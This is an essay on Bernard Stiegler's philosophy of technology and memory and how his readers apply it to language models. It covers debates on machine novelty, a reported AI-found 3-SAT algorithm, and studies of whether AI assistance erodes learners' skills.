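# Bernard Stiegler's ideas in debates about AI and automation

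## Stiegler's concepts of memory, knowledge and automation

Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) was a French philosopher of technology. He argued that human thought depends on the tools and records that hold memory outside the body, and that automation can strip people of knowledge as well as jobs. In a magazine interview, Ballast's *Bernard Stiegler : « Le capitalisme conduit à une automatisation généralisée »* (2019), he said that a government economic plan ruined his bar in the 1970s, that he robbed banks because he needed the money, and that he took up philosophy in prison with the help of a friend, the philosopher Gérard Granel. He later wrote a doctorate under Jacques Derrida, the founder of deconstruction, and ran a research institute at the Centre Pompidou in Paris. His main work is the three-volume *Technics and Time* (1994–2001). Manche (2021) points out in *The problem is proletarianisation,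 not capitalism* that it takes its cue from a footnote in *Capital* where Marx regretted the lack of a critical history of technology. *Automatic Society* (2015) extended the project to algorithms and big data. Stiegler died in August 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and the systems he discussed were mostly search engines, social networks, autocompletion and robots.

### Memory outside the body

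Stiegler built his theory of memory on a problem from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the study of experience from the first-person point of view). Husserl asked how anyone can hear a melody when only one note sounds at a time. He answered that the listener still holds the note just past while hearing the present one. He called this primary retention and counted it as part of perception. Recalling the tune the next morning is secondary retention, or memory in the ordinary sense. Stiegler added tertiary retention, which is memory stored outside the body in a technical support such as a book, a recording or a database.

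Stiegler (2014), in *Organology of Dreams and Archi-Cinema*, used the example of hearing one recording twice to show that a recording is more than a copy of what the mind already does. Listeners retain only part of a piece of music, which they select using criteria drawn from past experience. By the second playing, the first hearing has become part of that experience, so the criteria have changed and the listener picks out different things, perhaps a bass line or a change of key they now expect. At two concerts, the musicians might account for the difference, but a recording sounds identical each time. Stiegler dated this new experience of music to 1877, the year of the phonograph. He also allowed that repetition can have the opposite effect, with listeners getting a little less from each playing until only habit is left.

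The example persuasively shows that a technical object can alter what people perceive, but Stiegler wanted it to support a broader argument. In a 2014 debate with the Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy, published in English as *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016), he said that secondary retentions condition primary ones, and acknowledged that this was his own view and not exactly Husserl's. He also argued that some kinds of thinking cannot exist without an external support. The Greek geometer Thales could check a proof step by step because he had set the steps down outside his head. This is a good argument about geometry, but the claim that all thinking works this way is much larger. Stiegler defended it by widening the idea of stored memory to include every made object. On this account, humans inherit their genes, acquire memories of their own, and also receive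 what earlier generations left in their tools, starting with chipped stone.

Stiegler used the term grammatization for breaking a continuous activity, such as speech or gesture, into separate units that people or machines can record and reproduce. A technical support can store an activity only after this has happened. Alphabetic writing does this to speech, machine tools do it to the movements of a hand, and likes and clicks on a social network do it to friendship. Grammatization is not a loss in itself, since texts and musical scores depend on it. But a machine can take over a skill only once someone has broken it into steps, so *Proletarianization, Deproletarianization, and the Rise of the Amateur* (Dillet, 2017) treats grammatization as the condition of proletarianization, the process that worried Stiegler most.

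### Three stages of proletarianization

Stiegler uses "proletarianization" to mean that people lose knowledge when it passes into a machine or procedure they do not control. This may or may not bring poverty or unemployment. Dillet explains that Stiegler took the word from Marx but defined it by lack of knowledge instead of lack of ownership of the means of production, and applied it to a condition instead of a class, so a well-paid executive can be a proletarian.

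Stiegler's *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society* divides the history into three stages, each with its own kind of tertiary retention. In the nineteenth century, workers lost their *savoir-faire*, or know-how, to mechanical traces built into machines. His model is the passage in Marx's *Grundrisse* known as the "Fragment on Machines". The skill that a craftsman brings to a tool is built into the factory machine, and the worker is left to watch over it.

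In the twentieth century, broadcasting and marketing deprived consumers of *savoir-vivre*, the knowledge of how to live. In the Ballast interview, Stiegler gave the example of bringing up children. He said parents no longer direct their children's attention because marketing does it through the smartphone and the video game. Dillet adds planned obsolescence as another cause. A household that must replace its phone every two years keeps adjusting to new devices and never has time to settle into a way of living with any of them.

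In the third stage, which belongs to the present century and to digital traces, people lose the capacity to theorize and deliberate. Stiegler's favourite example was Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, who testified before Congress after the crash of 2008. According to Stiegler, Greenspan defended himself by saying that nobody understood the financial system any longer, and this made him a proletarian as Marx and Engels had defined one. The example is striking but weak, because Stiegler himself reported, in the debate with Rouvroy, that Greenspan had identified a specific fault in the models, which were built on only twenty years of data. Greenspan had therefore not lost the ability to theorize, though he may have stopped using it while the models seemed to work.

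Stiegler's other piece of evidence was "The End of Theory", a 2008 article in *Wired* by its editor, Chris Anderson, who argued that with enough data, correlations make scientific models unnecessary. The article shows that people held this idea, but not that scientists gave up theories. Şan (2022), in *Bernard Stiegler'in Teknoloji Felsefesi Problemleri*, cites the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's reply that research cannot do without hypotheses, however good algorithms are at finding correlations. Of the three stages, this one matters most for AI but has the weakest evidence in Stiegler's own texts.

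Stiegler held that knowledge exists only because people put it into external form, and that they normally take it back in, as when a student reads a proof and learns to do it. Proletarianization is the exception, in which people externalize knowledge and nobody needs to reabsorb it. His example was taxi drivers who follow a GPS. Because the route is in the device, the driver never learns the city, and Uber can eventually replace the driver with a robot. Whether his criticism applies to a notebook or any other aid therefore depends on whether its users end up able to do more themselves.

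### The pharmakon

Near the end of Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth, inventor of number and geometry, presents his invention of writing to King Thamus as a *pharmakon* for memory and wisdom. The Greek word means a drug, which can be a remedy or a poison. Thamus replies that the inventor of an art is not the best judge of the good or harm it will do. He predicts that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memory. They will have a means of reminding themselves, and will seem to know a great deal while knowing very little.

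Stiegler read this as the first description of proletarianization, more than two thousand years before industrial factories. He insisted that Socrates does not ask anyone to give up writing. In Stiegler's view, writing began a new age of knowledge and was the only means of fighting the sophists, who exploited its illusions. Derrida had already made the pharmakon famous in an essay on Plato. Stiegler admired the essay but complained that it did not explain how to turn a poison into a remedy, which he considered the decisive question.

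Stiegler called every technique a *pharmakon*, meaning both a remedy and a poison. He did not oppose technology, because he thought humans had never existed without it, but he also rejected the view that it is a neutral set of tools whose effects depend only on the user's ends. In *Bernard Stiegler* (Heidenreich and Weber-Stein, 2024), an interview recorded six weeks before he died, he said that a mason who has worked with a hammer for years has a different body and mind because of it. In his view, people can choose how a technique changes them. He called it adoption when they learn a technique well enough to make it their own, and adaptation when they merely adjust to it. Morphine, for example, can be taken for a short time against pain by someone who understands it, but someone who doesn't may become addicted. Adoption takes time, and he thought digital products now arrive too fast to allow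 it.

When interviewers suggested that heroin is worse than caffeine whatever the circumstances, Stiegler replied, "No pharmakon is bad per se," and made no exception even for the atomic bomb. He argued that toxicity depends on the situation, and that people need expert or practical knowledge to tell a good use from a bad one in each case. The weakness of this idea is that if harms show the poison and benefits show the remedy, no outcome could count against it. Regulators also cannot use it to decide which products to worry about.

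Ballast's interviewer put to Stiegler the standard objection that handing lesser tasks to a machine, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, frees the mind for higher ones, as writing once did. Stiegler answered that this would be true if new institutions of knowledge taught people how to use the technology, but that without them the pharmakon necessarily poisons. This answer commits him to more than the general idea that a pharmakon is both remedy and poison, because it could turn out to be false.

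### Algorithmic governmentality

In his account of how digital systems exercise power, Stiegler drew on the concept of algorithmic governmentality from Rouvroy and Berns's *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation* (2013). The term adapts "governmentality", Michel Foucault's word for how those in power steer conduct, and means steering conduct by processing large data sets instead of through law, norms and debate.

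At Stiegler's seminar in October 2014, Rouvroy explained how companies and agencies collect fragments of behaviour that mean little to the people who leave them, and how algorithms combine these fragments into profiles that cover many people at once. Operators then act on the profile by sending a signal that triggers a reflex, or by arranging the surroundings so that some actions become impossible, without needing to persuade or threaten anyone. People can disobey a law and then argue their case in court, but this kind of pre-emption prevents them from doing either. She imagined a life insurer that combs online forums for signs of domestic violence and charges the victims more. The pricing would be accurate, but it would destroy the solidarity that insurance is for. She also worried about judges who receive a computed risk of reoffending, since a judge who departs from the recommendation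 takes personal responsibility if the prisoner offends again.

Stiegler accepted most of Rouvroy's account and placed it in a longer history. He saw what she described as the latest stage of grammatization, following writing and the machine tool. This led him to a different politics. Rouvroy looked for resistance in whatever escapes digitization, such as bodily suffering or unrealized projects. Stiegler replied that everything can be digitized, and that what matters is whether it can be reduced to calculation. He rejected any ban on big data. He also thought the system irrational and bound to fail, partly for economic reasons. In a January 2015 lecture at Durham University, published online later, Stiegler (2018) summarized the thesis of *Automatic Society*, that algorithmic automation brings a decline in wage labour and, with it, the end of the Keynesian arrangement that redistributed productivity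 gains and kept the economy solvent.

Stiegler's forecasts of job losses were too confident. He told the 2014 seminar that Amazon was about to bring in ten thousand robots and fire everybody, but it kept hiring for years. His argument about knowledge does not depend on the forecast, because people can lose their skills while still employed.

### Entropy and disautomatization

Stiegler's economic argument rests on a more general claim that calculation closes off possibilities. An algorithm works on traces of what people have already done. Its suggestions shape what they expect and do next, and their behaviour becomes the next set of traces. If nothing interrupts this loop, the range of possibilities narrows, and the system moves towards a closed state that further computation cannot reverse. Stiegler called this a rise in entropy. Following the researcher Frédéric Kaplan, he gave the example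 of Google's exploitation of language, arguing that a business that profits from words while eroding the variety of languages will eventually have nothing left to exploit.

Physics defines entropy exactly. In Boltzmann's formula, S = k log W, it depends on the number of microscopic arrangements (W) compatible with a system's overall state, and in an isolated system it does not fall. Living things stay ordered by exporting disorder to their surroundings, which the physicist Erwin Schrödinger described as feeding on negative entropy. Stiegler's use of the term was close to the physical meaning when he wrote about steam engines and burnt fuel, but it was an analogy when he wrote about the entropy of a culture or a mind. He sometimes signalled this, as when he told Heidenreich and Weber-Stein that a heroin addict's brain has "if I can put it this way, more entropy". In the same answer, though,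 he offered "toxicity is entropy" as the more scientific way of speaking.

Claude Shannon's information theory offers a measure of entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, that applies to words as well as to molecules, but it assigns low entropy to uniform language, which is highly entropic in Stiegler's sense. If a writer uses four words equally often, the entropy is 2 bits. If autocompletion pushes one of them up to 97 per cent and leaves the others at 1 per cent each, entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. Stiegler conceded in *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society* that how to measure negentropy, his word for the opposite tendency, was an open problem, and that what looks entropic from one angle looks negentropic from another. His use of "entropy" is best read as shorthand for a loss of diversity and novelty. Researchers can measure diversity directly, and the second law of thermodynamics does not guarantee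 that it will decline.

Stiegler's answer to the closing loop was disautomatization, which means interrupting an automatic routine in order to interpret, decide or begin something new. A judge would be doing this if they read the risk score, found that it missed something about the prisoner and gave reasons for departing from it. Stiegler drew on Kant's distinction between understanding, which analyses what is given, and reason, which decides what to aim at. He held that machines can take over understanding but not reason, and he wanted the gains from automation to fund more of this deciding. He was therefore interested in contributory technology, meaning digital systems whose users help to produce and judge the content, rather than systems that only extract their data. His models included Wikipedia, where bots do the repetitive work, and free software. He and his colleagues began a ten-year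 experiment in Plaine Commune, a district north of Paris. They also proposed a contributory income, modelled on the French benefit scheme for performing artists, which would pay people to develop their abilities on condition that they used them in common projects.

In a lecture from his last years, which appeared online after his death, Stiegler (2023) treated AI as already an ordinary part of daily life and asked what its function should be at the end of the Anthropocene, the age in which human industry reshapes the planet. In the 2020 interview, he called it "artificial stupidity". He then said that he used Google Translate a lot because he could not speak Chinese, and that it flattened the nuances of what he wrote. He also declared there that nothing can be solved by calculation, which is plainly false as it stands and contradicts his remark to Rouvroy that interpretation requires calculation.

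Stiegler's considered position was the narrower claim that automated systems can lay out possibilities but cannot choose between them, because "to choose means, precisely, to disautomatize". As an argument about machines, this is incomplete because it defines choosing as something automatic systems do not do. That definition assumes the answer to a question that has to be investigated in later disputes over whether language models create anything new.

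## Whether language models can produce anything new

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is trained on a vast stock of written text and then writes text of its own. In Stiegler's vocabulary it is a tertiary retention, a memory outside the body, but one that writes as well as stores. Stiegler did not live to describe it this way, but Anne Alombert, a French philosopher who draws on his work, comes close. Her *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (February 2025) describes large language models as part of an industrial and automatic system of writing. She argues that people who ask one for a text hand over the activity of expression as well as memory. If such a system can only rearrange the text it was trained on, heavy use of it should narrow a culture, as Stiegler feared algorithms in general would, but if it can produce something new, the danger must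 lie elsewhere.

Stiegler held that human thought had always depended on technical supports, which makes it awkward for his readers to contrast a self-sufficient human mind with a mere machine. In *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models*, Celis Bueno and Markelj (2024) draw on Stiegler and Derrida to criticize the linguist Emily Bender, who regards language models as "stochastic parrots" that rearrange words without access to meaning. They argue that if writing helped to form human thought, nobody can draw such a sharp line between human language and its technical imitation. This argument removes one reason for denying that machines can create, but it doesn't show that they do.

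### Four views of ChatGPT

Daniel Ross, who translated many of Stiegler's books into English, gave the memorial lecture *Too Soon / Too Late* on the third anniversary of Stiegler's death (Ross, 2023). He asked whether ChatGPT was a leap beyond executing instructions or only the lifelike effect of more data, complexity and speed. He compared three answers and then gave his own.

Alombert and Giuseppe Longo, a mathematician and computer scientist in Paris, held that these machines "do not learn or invent". They defined novelty as the ability to imagine new configurations of meaning, and argued that living beings can do this because their learning serves aims, whereas an algorithm has none. Longo developed the case in *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, a chapter in the collection *Penser l'intelligence artificielle*, which the French graduate school EUR ArTeC (2026)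 announced in January 2026. He compared the output of a language model to a hurricane or a cloud, whose shape is unpredictable and always new. An onlooker may see an elephant in the cloud, but nothing creative has taken place. By contrast, a jazz singer who changes a few notes of a standard in front of an audience takes a risk, and for Longo the emotion of that risk shapes the invention.

Catherine Malabou, a French philosopher known for her work on the plasticity of the brain, once thought that only brains were plastic. She later came to see "a creative dimension" in machine learning, and gave the example of programs that find new moves in Go. The example is good but convenient for her side, because Go has fixed rules and a winner. Anybody can tell whether a strange move was a discovery or a blunder, but there is no such test for a strange line in a poem.

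In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, the Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui (2023) gives a more technical reason for taking the machines seriously, based on a contrast between linear and recursive machines. In a mechanical watch, which is linear, each gear drives the next, and when one fails the watch stops. A recursive machine feeds its results back into itself and adjusts. A learning machine can separate noise from useful input and improve how it decides. Hui therefore thinks that ChatGPT does "more than just pattern matching", and that critics who treat it as clockwork are making objections that apply to eighteenth-century machines. But he also calls this kind of reflection purely formal and insufficient for dealing with content, and notes that the machine still needs people, often poorly paid, to tell it which answers are right.

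Hui went further in *Kant Machine* (2026), calling recursivity the "soul" of generative AI. In *The Thinking Machine*, Lee (2026) replies that the word covers several operations. In training, an optimization procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce error. In use, the model predicts each word or word fragment from the ones before it, and the parameters typically don't change. Describing the model as a machine that improves itself while it talks therefore conflates training with use. Lee adds that no amount of feedback turns a goal set from outside into one the machine has given itself. He borrows Kant's image of a turnspit, which seems to move on its own once it has been wound up.

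Lee's criticism is a good objection to the claim that machines are autonomous, but a machine doesn't need to be autonomous to produce something new. A doctoral student whose supervisor picks the problem can still prove a new theorem.

Ross sided with Alombert and Longo for a different reason, based on Stiegler's early concept of the "idiotext". An idiotext is a memory that a person rewrites while reading it, as the listener does in Stiegler's example of the recording played twice. Ross calls this return of the past in altered form "recurrence" and says it has nothing to do with recursion in computers. In his account, computers receive data already formatted for them, whereas a person actively engages with what arrives and may find in it something they were waiting for without knowing it.

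Ross's distinction captures a real difference. Separate conversations with the same model normally leave its parameters unchanged, so the first does not affect the second. Within one conversation, though, earlier exchanges do alter later answers, and developers can use the record in further training. The remaining distinction mainly concerns desire and what an event means to the one who undergoes it. This does not settle whether a system without desires can produce something new.

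### The argument from probability

Alombert's article of 2025 gives the most explicit argument that it cannot. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model calculates the most probable sequences of signs on the basis of past texts.
2. In doing so it eliminates singular and improbable expressions, because they are too rare in the data.
3. Cultures renew themselves through improbable expressions, since a real invention departs from habit and majority opinion.
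4. Language models therefore threaten cultural renewal, and the threat will grow as generated text fills the internet and enters the training data of later models.

The description of how models calculate is roughly right about a single step and misleading about a whole text. A model assigns each possible next word a probability given the words before it, and the probability of a sentence is the product of these:

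P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A language model can easily write a sentence that nobody has written before, even if every word it chooses is probable. Suppose a sentence has twenty words, each with a conditional probability of 0.5, which is very high for a single word. The probability of the whole sentence is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If the model had one equally likely alternative at every step, it could have written more than a million different sentences, and most of them may appear nowhere in its training data.

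A language model's probabilities depend on context, so it does not simply reproduce the average of past expressions, as Alombert suggests it does. English speakers seldom write "furiously" after "sleep", but hardly any other word is likely after "colourless green ideas sleep", from Noam Chomsky's famous example of a grammatical but meaningless sentence. The preceding words can make a rare expression likely, and a user can supply a combination of words that no corpus contains.

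The calculation would not change Longo's view, because he already grants that models produce word sequences never seen before. He is right that this kind of novelty is easy to achieve. A shuffled pack of cards is almost certainly in an order that no pack has had before, but nobody considers shuffling inventive. The calculation shows that models can do more than repeat, but not whether what they add is worth anything.

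Training has also changed since critics settled on this description. Developers now train models by reinforcement on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass a test. The model makes many attempts, and the procedure raises the probability of whatever led to a correct one. A line of reasoning that is rare in past texts can therefore become the most probable one because it leads to correct answers.

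The second premise, that models eliminate the improbable, has more truth in it. Longo describes two common ways of choosing the next word. In top-k sampling, the program picks at random among the k most probable candidates. In top-p sampling, it picks from the smallest group of most probable candidates whose combined probability passes a set threshold. Both methods exclude the least probable words, so if writers use a word one time in a hundred in a given place and it misses the cut-off, the program will never use it there.

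Whether the rare word survives depends on what people do. Suppose half of the next training set is generated text without the word and half is human text that still has it. The word's frequency falls from one in a hundred to one in two hundred, and stays there as long as human writers keep their habits. It disappears if generated text replaces human text altogether, or if people read so much generated text that they stop using the word themselves. This last possibility is Stiegler's closed loop, and it makes Alombert's worry about later models reasonable. But developers can loosen or remove the cut-off, and because it works on single words, it does not stop a series of ordinary words from expressing an unusual thought.

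As for the third premise, improbability cannot be what renews a culture, since a page of random letters is also highly improbable. Alombert herself says that inventions come from an original *interpretation* of the past and may take decades to find an audience. That is more plausible, but it explains renewal by interpretation rather than improbability. It also gives readers a role in renewal. In *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User*, Mollema (2024) compares language models to the "literature machine" imagined by the novelist Italo Calvino, which combines words until one combination takes on an unexpected meaning for a human reader. Mollema doesn't think that such a machine has a mind. But if culture can renew itself in this way, a model might contribute without interpreting anything.

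### Chance, calculation and discovery

ChatGPT usually produces different texts when given the same request twice. According to Ross, Alombert and Longo attribute this to a randomizer that the programmers deliberately added. Without it, the same instruction applied to the same data would give the same result, and the machine would no longer seem creative. Longo says the makers introduced chance to make people believe the machine was creative.

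This is a fair account of why two answers differ, but it does not show whether either is new. A program could list every possible string of symbols in a formal language, shortest first, and check whether each is a valid proof of some unproved statement. It would use no chance, so it would do the same thing every time it ran. Yet if the statement had a proof, the program would eventually find it, and people would then know something they did not know before. For most problems the search would take far too long to be practical, but the example shows that a fixed procedure can produce a result no one foresaw. The randomizer is useful in practice because it lets a model try several routes, but a discovery made without it would still be new.

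Stiegler's argument that calculation closes off possibilities involves the same confusion. He thought that only living beings can produce a "bifurcation", a turn that the past did not contain. Vanvlasselaer's master's thesis, *Un avenir commun au sein de la société numérique* (2025), relies heavily on Stiegler but disagrees with him on this point. Vanvlasselaer finds the argument sound for classical algorithms but weaker, and probably wrong, for artificial neural networks, and he suggests that technical change has overtaken it. He reasons that if the human ability to bifurcate comes from consciousness, and consciousness depends on how a system is connected and not on what it is made of, then nobody can rule out that ability in machines in advance.

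Vanvlasselaer presents this as a personal opinion, but his argument is harder to defend than it needs to be. Philosophers strongly disagree about whether a neural network could be conscious. A trained network also carries out arithmetic as strictly as any older program, so neural systems are as calculable as classical ones. A simpler objection is that Stiegler treated whatever a machine can calculate as already known, although mathematics is full of calculable things that nobody knows.

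### The 3-SAT result

Longo made the dispute easier to test by turning to mathematics. He wrote that every new proof requires inventing new concepts and structures, and that language models cannot produce proofs by contradiction, in which one assumes the opposite of a statement and derives an absurdity. He was wrong about proofs by contradiction, which models routinely write. Events in October 2026 also cast doubt on his claim that every new proof requires new concepts.

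3-SAT is a logic puzzle with a list of conditions on n variables, each of which can be true or false. Every condition offers three options, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to find out whether some assignment satisfies all the conditions. Trying every assignment means checking up to 2ⁿ of them. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) puts the hypothesis plainly as the statement that the worst-case time is exponential. If the hypothesis holds, a cleverer method might shrink the exponent by a constant factor, but the exponent would still grow in proportion to n.

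The AI company Anthropic (2026) refuted the hypothesis in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. In 2^o(n), the exponent grows more slowly than n. With 100 variables, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, while an exponent of √n, used here only as an illustration, would give 1,024. The new algorithm also solves the harder problem of counting all the satisfying assignments. An internal version of the company's model Claude discovered the result, and a formal version exists in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) that, according to the paper, the model found the core algorithm without any human intervention. OpenAI announced its own refutation at almost the same time.

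The case is particularly awkward for the argument from probability. Hundreds of papers had taken the hypothesis as their starting point, so a machine that could only return the average of past expressions should have gone on assuming it. Instead, a model produced a correct result that went against what the literature in its field took for granted. Longo must now accept either that the model invented new concepts or that, contrary to his principle about proofs, a new proof of the first importance did not need any.

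Earlier results that year pointed in this direction, with varying amounts of human help. In March the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported, in a note quoted by Willison (2026), that Claude had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Knuth, who had been sceptical of generative AI, welcomed a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving". In August Anthropic described a new result on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers, which Claude reached only after "some encouraging prompts". People at least kept that attempt going, whereas the central idea in the 3-SAT case seems not to have needed even that.

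Alombert, Longo and Ross could best reply that finding a result differs from interpreting it. Humans had asked the question and spent decades making it important. A proof checker establishes that the steps are valid, but someone still has to work out why the method succeeds, which other beliefs must be given up and what to ask next. Anthropic's page for the paper lends this some support, since it carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". In Stiegler's terms, such a theorem is a tertiary retention that hardly anyone has yet internalized.

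I think this reply is a good one, but it requires large concessions. Anyone who makes it accepts that machines can produce novelty, which Alombert and Longo denied, and that calculation does not always eliminate the improbable. People are left with giving a result its meaning and deciding what to pursue. Even this role needs a definition that does not exclude machines from the start, as Stiegler's account of choice did. Anthropic released the zeta result with Claude's own explanation of how it reached it. Anyone who says that this explanation is not interpretation has to name something it lacks, and answering "a living author" would only restate the conclusion.

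### New sentences, similar texts

Mathematics is also the field best suited to machines, because proofs can be checked for errors. Alombert was writing mostly about ordinary expression, where no test can distinguish a fresh phrase from a silly one. A theorem about 3-SAT provides little evidence about whether emails, essays and novels are becoming more alike.

Alombert's prediction of standardized culture concerns many texts taken together, so it may come true even though her argument about novelty fails. A thousand students could each receive an essay that no one has written before, and the essays could still share a tone, a structure and a stock of examples. The prediction needs its own evidence, and she offers a mechanism but no measurements. A suitable test would give comparable groups of people the same writing tasks, let only some groups use a model, and measure how much the texts within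 each group resemble one another. Repeating the test later without the model would show whether the similarity persisted in what people wrote on their own.

The mechanism alone does not settle the question. Vanvlasselaer admits that nobody has established a law for cultural diversity, which might as easily grow as shrink, but then postulates a decline by analogy with thermodynamics. Alombert says that uniformity is not inherent in digital writing. She blames near-monopolies that build their products for general automation and data collection, and she contrasts ChatGPT with Wikipedia, where contributors debate and revise each other's texts. This claim fits poorly with her statement that probabilistic calculation *systematically* removes the singular, but it is more useful. A company that gives hundreds of millions of people one assistant with one default style will make their writing much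 more alike than a company whose tool shows each writer several different drafts to question.

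## Whether generative AI takes knowledge away from its users

A student can hand in a chatbot's essay in which every sentence is original and learn nothing from it. Stiegler would have called this proletarianization, though his examples came mostly from factories, marketing and finance. Several of his readers have extended the idea to generative AI, but they disagree about what people lose.

### What users hand over

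Alombert argues that delegating expression to a chatbot goes deeper than delegating memory to writing, because expression exercises several faculties at once. Someone who writes to a friend about a funeral has to remember the day and imagine how the friend will read the letter. In her view, each person has a style because no two people have the same experiences or desires. Someone who has a chatbot write the letter and only reads it through practises neither memory nor imagination, and risks becoming dependent on the chatbot. This is plausible for people who delegate the whole letter, but less so for those who write a draft and ask what is unclear in it.

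The title of Alombert's 2025 book, *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On Artificial Stupidity"), refers to the stupidity that AI systems could produce among people. In *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026), she said that asking whether an algorithm is itself stupid makes no more sense than asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. She argued that these systems could make people stupid by destroying some of their mental capacities and, above all, by burying worthwhile work under insipid text and images. Her examples were generated tracks on music platforms and generated papers that endanger peer review. She called the result a collective loss of meaning rather than a defect in anyone's intellect. In the extreme case, one AI writes a prompt for a second, whose answer becomes the prompt for a third, and nobody interprets anything along the way.

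This definition limits what tests of individual skill can show about her thesis, because a scientific journal could fill up with worthless papers while each reader remained as capable as before.

In *Proletarianization of the Mind*, Nony (2024) writes that the problem is that AI is a network of automated programs that intensifies the proletarianization already under way in older media, not that ChatGPT can produce a poem. She distinguishes two kinds of tertiary retention. When people write notes, both writer and reader carry the knowledge themselves. When an application records behaviour for another program to analyse, machines make the memory for other machines, and they collect it before the person concerned has recognized it as information. Nony calls this "preemption".

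Her distinction describes data collection well, but it stretches the concept of proletarianization, because a person who never knew the pattern in their own clicks has not lost that knowledge. They may lose a say in how others use it, but that is a loss of power, which tests of skill cannot measure.

In *The University Within the Limits of Automated Knowledge*, Hui (2026), who wrote his doctorate under Stiegler, discusses universities, which are meant to help people take knowledge back in. He expects generative AI to produce more knowledge than humans can before long. If it also teaches more patiently than many professors, universities could shrink into technical departments that maintain the machines. Hui accepts that AI will transform universities, but he thinks their basic function is to be a place where people dispute knowledge and reason together. He compares a student who would like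 to take an AI pill, skip the classes and still graduate with honours to members of the public in Kant's *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), who want experts to get them into heaven after a wicked life and keep them healthy after years of excess.

Hui also uses the term "artificial stupidity", but for AI used mainly to predict and steer people's behaviour, sell to them or watch them. He thinks that even if machines take over producing knowledge, people will still need to know how to live well together. This kind of knowledge is close to what Stiegler called *savoir-vivre*, and it concerns the purpose of education more than any particular skill.

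In *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, Hua (2026) describes professionals in medicine, law and business who say what they want, let an AI system write the document and then take institutional responsibility for it. Drawing on Stiegler's idea of grammatization, Hua argues that the machine now turns continuous speech into written text. As documents become easy to produce, checking them becomes the bottleneck, and office workers turn into auditors.

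Approving generated contracts works well for a lawyer who has written hundreds of them and can see that a clause is missing. But a trainee who has only approved generated contracts may sign ones they could not have written. Omissions are hard to notice without knowing what belongs in the text, even though people can often judge what they cannot make, as restaurant critics do. Hua proposes software that links each claim to its evidence and makes users pause before approving. The paper is largely a forecast, and in its central scenario the change happens between 2035 and 2045.

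### Three claims that need different evidence

The charge that AI proletarianizes its users can mean that they perform worse once the tool is taken away, that this loss lasts, or that it benefits the tool's owners. People often treat these three claims as interchangeable.

To test whether using AI worsens performance, researchers can let one group practise with the tool and a comparable group without it, then test both unaided. To show that the loss lasts, they would have to test the same people again months later, preferably after some practice without AI, because a skill that returns within a week was only rusty. To test the claim about owners, they would need economic evidence on whether people who have lost a skill pay more or find it harder to leave, and whether companies choose designs that deepen dependence when equally useful alternatives exist.

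Losing a skill also differs from never acquiring it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) separates people who are still developing a skill from those who already have it. Controlled studies mostly test students and novices, and they do not follow real-world behaviour over long periods. Usage records come mostly from skilled workers but do not show what anyone is learning. There is therefore least evidence on whether competent people gradually become less competent, which is what the word "loss" most naturally suggests.

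### Performance without the tool

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did about 48 per cent better in mathematics practice than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower in a later closed-book exam. Another group used a version of GPT-4 that steered them towards hints instead of full solutions. They improved even more in practice, and did not score significantly lower in the exam than students without AI.

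In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), Shen and Tamkin found that AI assistance similarly reduced learning among adults. They asked developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), those with the assistant scored about 17 per cent lower on a test of concepts, code reading and debugging, and were not significantly faster. Developers who used the assistant in certain ways, such as generating code and then working to understand it, or asking only conceptual questions, still learned well. However, they chose these approaches themselves, so they may have been stronger learners to begin with. The experiment also concerned a new skill, so it does not show that programmers lose what they already know.

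Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether a change in the software can prevent the harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 adults in Britain practised on ten fraction problems and then attempted six more without help. One group practised without AI. The others had an assistant that explained the method by default and gave the full answer only on request. After each practice problem, some of them received a short message about how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice and what to watch for next. Some earned points, which fell from ten to one if they asked for the full answer. Another group had both.

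Access to the assistant by itself made no significant difference to test scores. Participants who had it without messages or special points solved 62 per cent of the test problems, against 65 per cent in the group without AI, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The points did not significantly reduce requests for answers or improve test scores. The messages seemed to help. Across the groups with AI, people who received them solved about 66 per cent of the problems and the rest about 60 per cent. People who received messages were as likely as users of the plain assistant to ask for at least one complete answer, but less likely to ask again on the next problem.

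The evidence that the messages help is not strong. The odds of a correct answer were 1.51 times as high with them, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 2.33, which just includes 1, or no effect. The result counts as significant because Maier and colleagues had preregistered a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. Participants were also tested immediately after practice, and the messages only brought them back to roughly the level of people who had never had AI.

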